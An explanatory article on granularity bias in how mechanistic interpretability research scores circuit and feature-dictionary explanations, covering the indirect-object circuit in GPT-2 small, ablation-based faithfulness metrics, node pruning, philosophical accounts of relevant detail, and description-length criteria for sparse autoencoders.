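# Granularity bias in judging mechanistic explanations of neural networks

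## Parts, levels and scores in mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at what happens inside it. A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour names the internal parts that produce it and describes how they interact. A behaviour has many such explanations because a network has no single obvious division into parts. One researcher may describe the same behaviour with a handful of large components and another with thousands of small ones. Researchers compare explanations using numerical scores, so it matters whether the scores are biased towards a particular level of detail. If a score rises simply because an explanation divides the network into smaller pieces, a high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

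### One behaviour at three levels

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time.

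The broadest explanation is an algorithm with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. This describes what the model might be computing, but it becomes a mechanistic explanation only once somebody ties the steps to parts of the model.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts that matter here. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, two kinds of component add to the vector. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by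 a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. An activation is the value that any of these parts takes on a particular input.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues tied the algorithm to 26 of them, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together detect the repetition in a second way. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Backup name mover heads take over the copying if the ordinary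 name movers stop working.

The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about where the first "John" stood, but Wang and colleagues, working at the level of heads, did not establish how the model encodes that position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found out by breaking the output of each attention layer into features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. They switched off features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered. All three respond to a repeated name and depend on whether its first occurrence came before or after the word "and". To check this without relying on features, they replaced the activations of the relevant layers with activations from altered sentences. Sentences with new names and added filler, but with the repeated name still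 on the same side of "and", preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, relative to deleting the activations outright. Sentences that only swapped "and" for "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a distinction that doesn't show at the level of attention heads. GPT-2 small answers "Mary" whether the sentence begins "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary", and it uses the same attention heads in both cases but completely different features. If "Mary" follows "and", the model retrieves the name through a feature for things that come after "and". If "Mary" comes first, it relies on a feature for whatever is likely to be the main topic of the text.

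There are two mechanisms here if we count features and one if we count heads, and neither count is obviously wrong. We need the features to explain why the word "alongside" disrupts the model. The heads, or even the bare algorithm, are more useful for a single description that covers every sentence of this type. Ge and colleagues accept that their detailed account may not carry over to other inputs, and call this "a trade-off between granularity and universality".

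### Four senses of "finer"

Granularity is how finely an explanation divides the network or the concepts used to describe it. Calling one explanation "finer" than another can mean at least four different things, though people use the word as if there were one scale.

Most often it refers to the size of the units. A head is smaller than a layer and a neuron is smaller than a head. The choice changes the bookkeeping enormously: in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, the language model Llama-3.2-1B consists of 528 nodes at one setting and 1,179,648 neurons at another. (Even "neuron" is slippery. Some authors keep the word for the middle of an MLP layer and others use it for any single number in any internal vector.)

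An explanation can also be finer by including more units of the same size. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They searched for explanations that used 30 to 2,000 of these connections, and expected the larger ones to match the model better but be harder to interpret.

Explanations can also differ in how narrow their concepts are. Kissane and colleagues found a feature in a two-layer model that is active when the word "board" should come next because the text is repeating itself. It was one of hundreds of such features, each for a different token. A single feature for "the text is repeating itself" would cover them all. Researchers use the term feature splitting when a larger dictionary of features replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

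Lastly, a variable in an explanation can take more or fewer values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would also have pecked if it were scarlet. A variable with two values, red and not red, gives a better explanation here than one with a value for every shade.

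*Causal Abstraction* also divides the simplification of a detailed causal model into three operations, which help distinguish the senses. Marginalization drops variables, which leaves fewer units. Variable merge combines several variables into one larger unit. Value merge combines several values of the same variable. Broadening a concept takes a variable merge followed by a value merge. For example, to turn hundreds of "this token comes next" features into one feature for repetition, a variable merge first combines them into a single variable that still records which of them are active. A value merge then reduces this to whether any of them is active.

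Because the operations are separate, an explanation can become finer in one respect and coarser in another. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give an example from subject-verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are". In the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes, mostly features, accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The explanation in features uses more specific concepts and far fewer units. (The comparison flatters the features somewhat, since some of the nodes were large leftover terms that the features had failed to capture, as Marks and colleagues point out.)

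Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the same behaviour in a larger model, pythia-1b. Their explanation again has three steps. Ten neurons recognise whether the subject is singular or plural, one attention head carries that information to the place where the verb will go, and eight more neurons favour the matching verb form. Inside the head, Yao and colleagues narrowed the relevant signal to one dimension out of 256. This explanation reaches smaller units than the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues, but it has only 19 units. The behaviours and models differ, so the counts don't establish which explanation is better, but they show that it makes little sense to ask which is "finer" without saying in what respect.

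### Circuits and ablation

Both accounts are examples of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. One can picture the whole network as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that uses its output. The circuit is a smaller graph inside it.

To test such a claim, researchers ablate the rest of the network by replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit, and see whether the behaviour survives. Zero ablation sets this activity to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with an average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the activity from a different input, often one that calls for a different answer. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because it is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on an earlier part's usual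 output as if it were a constant. They instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Averaging keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as their grammar, and removes what varies, so the choice of comparison sentences partly determines what the circuit has to explain.

There is a good deal of freedom in all this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation test:

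- the granularity of the graph
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to replace them with
- at which token positions
- whether the replacement destroys the original signal or restores it
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

They found that scores for the same circuit can change a lot with seemingly minor choices of this kind. The first item matters most here because it makes a level of detail part of the test before anyone computes a score.

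### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The most common score for a circuit is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Marks and colleagues use a normalised version:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, $m(M)$ is its value for the full model, $m(C)$ is its value with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its value with everything ablated. A common choice for $m$ is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities, so in the earlier example $m$ would be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A circuit that does only as well as the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1.

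Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87 per cent of the model's performance. The normalised formula would also give 87 per cent if the fully ablated model scored zero.

The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit that leaves out components which oppose the right answer can score above 1, while a neuron-level circuit for the indirect-object task in *CircuitKIT* scored −0.35 under zero ablation, worse than no circuit at all. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the aim. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates two aims that had both been called "faithfulness". A higher score is better if the goal is to find the parts that help the model do the task, but the best score is 1 if the goal is to describe everything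 the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

The entire network is perfectly faithful to itself, so judging a circuit also requires considering its size. *MIB* does this by averaging faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. But size is hard to compare across levels. In *CircuitKIT*, keeping 70 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B means keeping either 371 nodes or 825,754 neurons. *MIB* treats a neuron as a fraction of the component it belongs to, so one neuron out of a thousand adds a thousandth of what the whole component would add to the circuit's size. This convention is sensible, but counting the things a reader has to understand would rank some circuits differently.

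A circuit can also be faithful and still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a network has two identical sub-circuits that run side by side, and either one is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only one of them will be perfectly faithful. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small: when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads stepped in. They therefore asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. The test is to remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model and see whether the two still behave alike. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

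$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads at every position, so Wang and colleagues sampled. With random subsets, and with whole classes of heads, the scores were small. With subsets that they had searched for in order to break the circuit, the score rose as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. So the same circuit that did well on faithfulness did badly on the hardest test of completeness.

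Their remaining criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every component $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other components such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head seems to have little effect until the heads it backs up are removed. All 26 heads passed, meaning that each made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

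The vocabulary is not standard. Marks and colleagues define completeness as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, and the ideal value is 0, since nothing should be left to explain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses a completeness measure on which low values are good. Saying that one circuit has "higher completeness" than another is therefore close to useless unless the reader knows which measure was used.

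### Feature dictionaries and their scores

Researchers have to find a network's features because, unlike heads and neurons, they aren't specified by its architecture. They look for features because heads and neurons tend to do several unrelated things. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90 per cent perform at least two tasks. One head, for example, copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses.

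A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the network's activations. Sparse means that only a few directions are in use at a time. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation vector $x$, computes from it a much longer list $f$ of feature activations, and uses them to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. In the version of Ge and colleagues, training minimises

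$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second term penalizes the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary in advance. Ge and colleagues used 24,576 features for vectors of length 768, or 32 per dimension. Marks and colleagues used 64 per dimension.

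Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its accuracy and sparsity. To measure accuracy, they can report the reconstruction error, or they can run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse its predictions become. The reconstruction is never perfect, and in the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues it missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on an input. Kissane and colleagues report that their dictionary for layer 5 of GPT-2 small has an L0 of 20 and recovers 85 per cent of the prediction quality lost when the layer's attention output is set to zero.

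Neither measure captures how broad or narrow the features are. A dictionary with one feature for repetition might have about the same L0 as a dictionary with hundreds, one per token. The network itself also may not use the features an SAE finds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this as a reason to work mainly with heads, MLP layers and neurons, arguing that feature dictionaries are not necessarily "natural" to a model in the way its neurons are.

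### Granularity bias

A score has a granularity bias if it tends to favour one level of detail for reasons unrelated to how well the explanation accounts for the behaviour. The bias of a score $S$ is the average of $S(\text{finer}) - S(\text{coarser})$ over many pairs of explanations that account for the behaviour equally well, where one is finer than the other in some stated sense. The average is positive if the score favours finer explanations and negative if it favours coarser ones.

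This is harder to measure than to state because there is no agreed way to tell, without using the score, that two explanations are equally good. Possible standards include how exactly an explanation matches the network's behaviour, its description length (the number of bits needed to state it), its interchange intervention accuracy (how often the network responds as a simpler causal model predicts when one swaps activations between inputs), and how well it serves the user's purpose. People who use different standards may disagree about whether the same preference for detail is a bias.

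A difference in score between two levels is not enough to show granularity bias. When Yao and colleagues ablated a whole attention head, the model lost 67 per cent of its preference for the right verb. When they ablated only a single dimension inside the head, it lost 71 per cent. The single dimension scores higher because the head's other 255 dimensions push slightly towards the wrong verb. Some of the gap may also arise because Yao and colleagues searched for a dimension with a strong effect, but the higher score seems mostly to reflect something true about the head.

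In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits in two ways, once keeping only the connections in the circuit and once keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second, coarser test, but the improvement came from connections that the explanation does not mention. The coarser level is favoured here, so granularity bias does not always run toward detail.

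A biased score is also a different problem from a search method that can find only one kind of unit. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers in their main experiments, so their circuit could consist only of attention heads. The MLP layers do matter, since the model could no longer do the task when all of them after the first were knocked out. The circuit leaves them out because of a limit on the search, not a flaw in the faithfulness score. Similarly, a procedure that ranks SAE features will return SAE features even if a description in terms of heads would be better. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels.

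A biased score and a limited method require different checks. One can test a score for bias by giving it ready-made explanations at several levels and seeing how it ranks them. The check for a method is whether it could have returned the coarser explanation at all. The two problems are harder to separate in feature dictionaries, because the training objective is itself a score and also determines which features can be found.

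How serious granularity bias is for the field depends on three questions. Do circuit scores favour finer detail? Do the features in a dictionary become narrower as it grows, whether or not narrower features explain the network better? And do the proposed criteria for a good explanation select the same level when applied to the same network?

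## The view that fidelity comes first

One way to choose a level of detail is to ask which explanation matches the network best and consider simplicity only afterwards, which often favours the more detailed explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a model is therefore a well-defined question. If they are right, this would support putting fidelity first, since an elegant explanation could still be wrong about the network.

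### Reasons to prefer the finer account

Large components often have several functions, so a label like "the digit-copying head" can be misleading, and ablating such a head disturbs all its functions. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give this mixing of functions as a reason to look for circuits below the level of heads and MLP blocks.

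Detail is also easier to discard than to recover. Anyone who knows which neurons a circuit contains can work out which MLP blocks it uses, but they can't work out the neurons from a list of blocks. A researcher who doesn't yet know what they will need therefore has some reason to record the finer account and summarise it later. This works less well for concepts, because a list of hundreds of "this token comes next" features doesn't show that they belong together, and somebody has to notice that before they can summarise them as one feature for repetition.

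A summary may also leave out something rare and important. Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request through a mechanism that matters on one input in a thousand. If every input counts equally, an explanation that omits this mechanism but is otherwise perfect loses at most 0.1 per cent on an averaged score. On a narrow set of test sentences, it might lose nothing. Haider and colleagues warn that removing parts which seem unnecessary for a task could disable refusals or other safety-related pathways, though they did not test this. The argument is for including more parts, not for using smaller ones. A complete list of heads would be safer here than a list of neurons that left out the refusal mechanism.

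Finally, a tidy explanation can pass several tests and still be false. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine a brain region that seems to complete memories from partial cues. It becomes active when people perform the task, people can't perform the task without it, and stimulating it makes them report complete memories. An irrelevant region could produce all three results. Its activity may come after the memory has been completed, removing it may cause swelling in nearby regions, and stimulation may spread to those regions. Ablating a whole head or layer carries a similar risk, because it changes many things at once. Smaller interventions help distinguish the real mechanism from its surroundings.

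### Pruning from blocks down to neurons

Most automated searches for circuits remove connections between heads and MLP blocks. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of components, so the same search over neurons would take far too much computation. Haider and colleagues instead remove the components themselves, at several levels in a single run: attention blocks (all the heads in a layer), MLP blocks, single heads, neurons in the attention layers, and neurons at each of the two steps of an MLP layer.

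Each unit has a mask $m$, a number between 0 and 1 that determines its output:

$$h = m \cdot h^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m) \cdot h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $h^{\text{clean}}$ is the unit's activation on the original input, and $h^{\text{corrupted}}$ is its activation on a slightly altered input that calls for a different answer. For example, if the original is "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", the altered version might change 1950 to 1901. A mask of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, and a mask of 0 replaces it entirely with $h^{\text{corrupted}}$.

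GPT-2 small needs about 55,000 masks. Training adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_i \mathcal{L}_0(m_i)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match exactly. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises the circuit unless it scores the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. The last term penalises keeping units, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Haider and colleagues rescale this penalty at each level because the thousands of neurons would otherwise outweigh the dozen blocks. After training, they round every mask to 0 or 1, and removing a block also removes everything inside it.

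They tested the method in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and two others. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence like the one about the war with a later year. In the pronoun task, it has to continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". The table compares their circuits with those from edge pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for connections.

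| Task | Method | MLP blocks removed | Heads removed | Hidden MLP neurons removed | Connections removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Node pruning | 50% | 76% | 74% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Indirect object | Edge pruning | 0% | 43% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 75% | 78% | 91% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Pronouns | Edge pruning | 0% | 72% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
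| Greater-than | Node pruning | 50% | 94% | 91% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |
| Greater-than | Edge pruning | 0% | 75% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |

Edge pruning kept all 12 MLP blocks on every task. Node pruning removed between half and three quarters of them. In the blocks that remained, it also removed 47 per cent of the hidden neurons on the indirect-object task, 64 per cent on the pronoun task and 82 per cent on the greater-than task. An explanation in terms of whole blocks would give all the removed neurons a role in the behaviour, although the circuit performs the task well without them.

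The comparison is a little unfair to edge pruning, which never tries to remove individual neurons. Haider and colleagues count a unit as removed by edge pruning only if no connections to it remain, so the zeros partly reflect how the method works. More importantly for the fidelity view, the finer circuits match the full model less closely, with higher KL divergence on all three tasks, though only slightly higher on greater-than. The experiment is good evidence that blocks contain a lot that a given behaviour doesn't need, but it doesn't show that finer circuits are more faithful.

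Pruning may also create a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Haider and colleagues warn that replacing activity with zeros or averages can do this, and they use corrupted inputs partly to avoid it. Their circuits are incomplete in another way, because the masks show which units matter but not which of them exchange information, and a mechanistic explanation needs both.

Results on larger models give some support to the idea that one can recover a coarse account from a fine one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit for the indirect-object task contained 58 of the model's 512 heads. When Haider and colleagues examined what these heads attend to and how they affect the output, they found roles much like those of the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. They also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, where it removed 91 per cent of the heads on the indirect-object task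 and 94.5 per cent on the pronoun task.

But the finer units don't always help. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the circuit contained attention in only four of 48 layers. In those four layers it kept all 25 heads and about 97 per cent of the attention neurons, with a KL divergence of only 0.0047. The search could have removed parts of these attention blocks but removed very little. Naming the four blocks therefore describes the attention part of this circuit almost as accurately as listing more than 6,000 neurons.

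### All the relevant details

Philosophers of science have a similar problem. In *Getting the Details Just Right*, Kinney (2018) describes the problem of including the right amount of detail, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson called the "Goldilocks problem". If physics can in principle describe everything, then explanations in biology and economics always leave out some detail, and philosophers have to say why the omission sometimes makes those explanations better.

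Mechanists are philosophers who explain a system's behaviour through its parts and their organisation. Critics have accused them of being committed to the view that more detail is always better. Carl Craver, one of the main defenders of mechanistic explanation, denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

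In "Are More Details Better?" (2020), Craver and David Kaplan replied to the critics that a complete explanation includes all the *relevant* details. As Siegel and Craver put it, an explanation of how something works has to reveal some of the underlying mechanism but doesn't have to reveal all of it, and revealing more doesn't by itself make it more explanatory.

This view then depends on how one decides what is relevant. A common test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it as the requirement that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. In a neural network, researchers can test the first direction by ablating the part, and the second by giving the model different inputs and checking whether the part's activity changes. The test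 is contested because a clean experiment would seem to require changing the whole while holding its parts fixed, which is impossible.

Craver and Kaplan judge an explanation's completeness relative to a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another, so belonging to the mechanism isn't enough to make a detail relevant. *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, 2023) sets out a procedure based on this idea. For example, we might ask why a neuron's electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher.

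1. Identify the mechanism that produces the actual signal.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two that all the higher-peak mechanisms share.

The resulting list is the explanation. Other facts about the neuron don't answer the question, even if they describe working parts of the mechanism.

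Corrupted inputs play a similar role in node pruning. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text contains a year. Its activation is the same for 1950 and 1901, so swapping one for the other changes nothing and the neuron can be pruned. The same neuron might still be essential to explaining why the model produces a number rather than a word. Its relevance depends on the contrast, which the researcher sets by choosing the corrupted input.

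This makes the norm much weaker than "more is better", under which any true addition would improve an explanation. Here an addition helps only if it makes a difference to the contrast, and sometimes the best answer is quite abstract. Krickel and colleagues discuss why only some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits. One proposed answer is that the deficits appear when the disease has done more damage to the brain's most highly connected regions. The exact connections differ from patient to patient, and Krickel and colleagues argue that listing them would add nothing relevant. Similarly, someone who cares about fidelity in this sense could prefer an explanation in terms of attention heads to one in terms of neurons, if the differences between neurons don't matter to the question.

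The norm sets no stopping point, though. If a head makes a difference to the behaviour, its neurons presumably make a difference to the head, and the individual weights make a difference to the neurons. Siegel and Craver leave open whether explanations of this kind must continue down to fundamental physics or can end at some intermediate level. A neural network at least has a known lowest level, its parameters, but GPT-2 small has 124.5 million of them, and an explanation that included every one would differ little from the model itself.

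### A perfect copy explains nothing

The main objection to putting fidelity first is that a copy of the network would score perfectly without helping the researcher, who already has the network, understand it. The copy reproduces the network's behaviour on every input, including the rare and dangerous ones, so its faithfulness is 1 and its KL divergence is 0.

The copy contains every detail of the mechanism, so it satisfies a demand for all the relevant details, if that is the only demand. But it mixes them with a vast number of irrelevant ones and doesn't indicate which are which. This differs from the fault that Siegel and Craver criticise in models that merely redescribe the behaviour to be explained, as when somebody says that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue". Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, adds the missing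 condition, arguing that *only* causally relevant detail should appear in an explanatory model. The procedure of Krickel and colleagues, which lists only differences, also excludes the copy.

A defender of fidelity can accept all of this and treat fidelity as a floor. An explanation first has to match the network closely enough, and only then do other virtues count. Haider and colleagues define the aim of circuit discovery in this way:

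$$G^* = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G} |G'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_T(G') \le \mathcal{L}_T(G) + \epsilon$$

The goal is to find the smallest circuit $G'$ whose error on the task $T$ is at most $\epsilon$ worse than that of the full network $G$. A full copy of $G$ meets this limit, but any smaller circuit that also meets it is preferred. The limit rules out simple but inaccurate explanations before size is compared.

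This seems a good reply to the objection, but it leaves the choice of level largely open, partly because it doesn't settle how high to set the fidelity floor. On the indirect-object task, a maximum KL divergence of 0.2 would admit the edge-pruned circuit and reject the finer, node-pruned one, while a maximum of 0.5 would admit both. The score also depends on how one runs the ablation. There may sometimes be a natural place for the floor. When Haider and colleagues increased the weight on small circuits, performance stayed stable at first, then dropped sharply at $\lambda = 0.975$ for GPT-2 and around 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B. However, their training loss trades fidelity against size throughout, with no strict floor.

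The other problem is how to measure size when both indirect-object circuits meet the minimum fidelity. The node-pruned circuit has fewer heads or neurons, but the edge-pruned one has fewer connections. Counting connections puts node pruning at a disadvantage, because it assumes that all the remaining units are connected to each other. When Haider and colleagues also pruned connections in a separate run, they removed 97.1 per cent of them, and the resulting circuit had fewer connections than the edge-pruned one.

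Comparing blocks with neurons also requires deciding how much each counts. *MIB* counts a neuron as a fraction of its component, and Haider and colleagues rescale the penalty at each level. A different weighting could produce a different mixture of blocks and neurons that meets the same minimum fidelity, and requiring fidelity is no reason to prefer one weighting to another.

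## The view that the shortest adequate description is best

One way to compare the sizes of explanations at different levels is to measure them all in bits. A researcher writes each one out in full under the same code, discards those that match the network too loosely, and keeps the shortest of the rest. Under this rule, a finer explanation is better only if its extra parts shorten the rest of the description by more bits than they add.

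### Two-part codes

The proposal comes from the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which statisticians use to choose between models of the same data. Suppose we want to send a friend the results of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands tails 10 per cent of the time. At one bit per toss, this takes 1,000 bits. It is cheaper to describe the coin first and then send the results in a code that exploits the bias. The best possible code spends $\log_2(1/p)$ bits on a result with probability $p$. The average cost per toss is then the entropy,

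$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 0.469 bits, so the 1,000 tosses take about 469 bits, plus a few more to state the bias. In general,

$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

Both terms count. A "model" that simply lists all 1,000 results leaves nothing more to send, but the list itself takes 1,000 bits.

For a neural network, the explanation serves as the model, and the network's activations or behaviour are the data. This rules out a copy of the network as an explanation, since writing down the copy takes as many bits as writing down the network.

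### Choosing a feature dictionary by its length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: a list of the active features for each activation, and the dictionary that turns these lists back into activations. They first fix an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and then look for the SAE with the smallest description length (DL) that stays within it:

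$$\min \mathrm{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

In practice, this means training SAEs of several widths that all meet the tolerance, rounding their feature activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and comparing the number of bits. A rough upper bound on the cost of one activation is

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of active features, $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $B$ is the number of bits used to record how active a feature is. Identifying each active feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits. A larger dictionary can usually describe an activation with fewer features, but each one takes more bits to identify. $L_0$ counts only the features, so minimising it alone would mean enlarging the dictionary until every activation had its own entry and $L_0$ was 1.

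Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 small. An existing SAE for one of its layers has 25,000 features, with 65 active on average. At 7 bits for each feature's strength, it needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison favours the SAE a little, since its reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variance. The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the formula gives $7 + 128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or about 2,006 bits. The paper gives 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.

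With the corrected figure, the extreme dictionary gives a shorter description than the raw activations and one only about 40 per cent longer than the SAE's. The description would be shorter still if the dictionary had entries only for activations that occur in the dataset. For a dataset of a billion tokens, naming one of a billion entries takes about 30 bits, which would bring the total to 37 bits per token, far below the SAE's 1,405.

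This can't be right, because the formula omits the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition but then set it aside, because the sender sends the dictionary only once and its size per token becomes negligible as the dataset grows. That is true of the SAE, whose 25,000 features of 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits in total at the same precision, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But it isn't true of the most detailed dictionary, which grows with the dataset. Each of its entries takes 5,376 bits and serves a single token, so using it takes more bits than sending the raw activations.

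For dictionaries of ordinary size, the formula only weakly penalizes growth. Doubling the SAE to 50,000 features adds one bit to the name of each active feature, or 65 bits for 65 active features. The larger dictionary therefore gives a shorter total description if it needs only 62 active features instead of 65.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried their method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to reconstruct the images with the same error, then looked at samples of the features. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while wide dictionaries with few active features learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features resembled pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

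The strokes are larger than the fragments and less specific than the whole digits. They are also roughly what a person would choose, which is encouraging. But the evidence comes from visually inspecting features learned from simple images, and it is hard to know how far it applies to language models, where nobody knows in advance what the equivalent of strokes should be.

### Two small examples

A dictionary that uses fewer active features doesn't always need fewer bits to describe the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either on or off. One dictionary contains just these two and represents the combination by switching both on. Another, a small example of feature splitting, has three features (A alone, B alone, and A with B), at most one of which is on at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the larger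 one always has a lower L0 because it needs only one active feature when A and B occur together.

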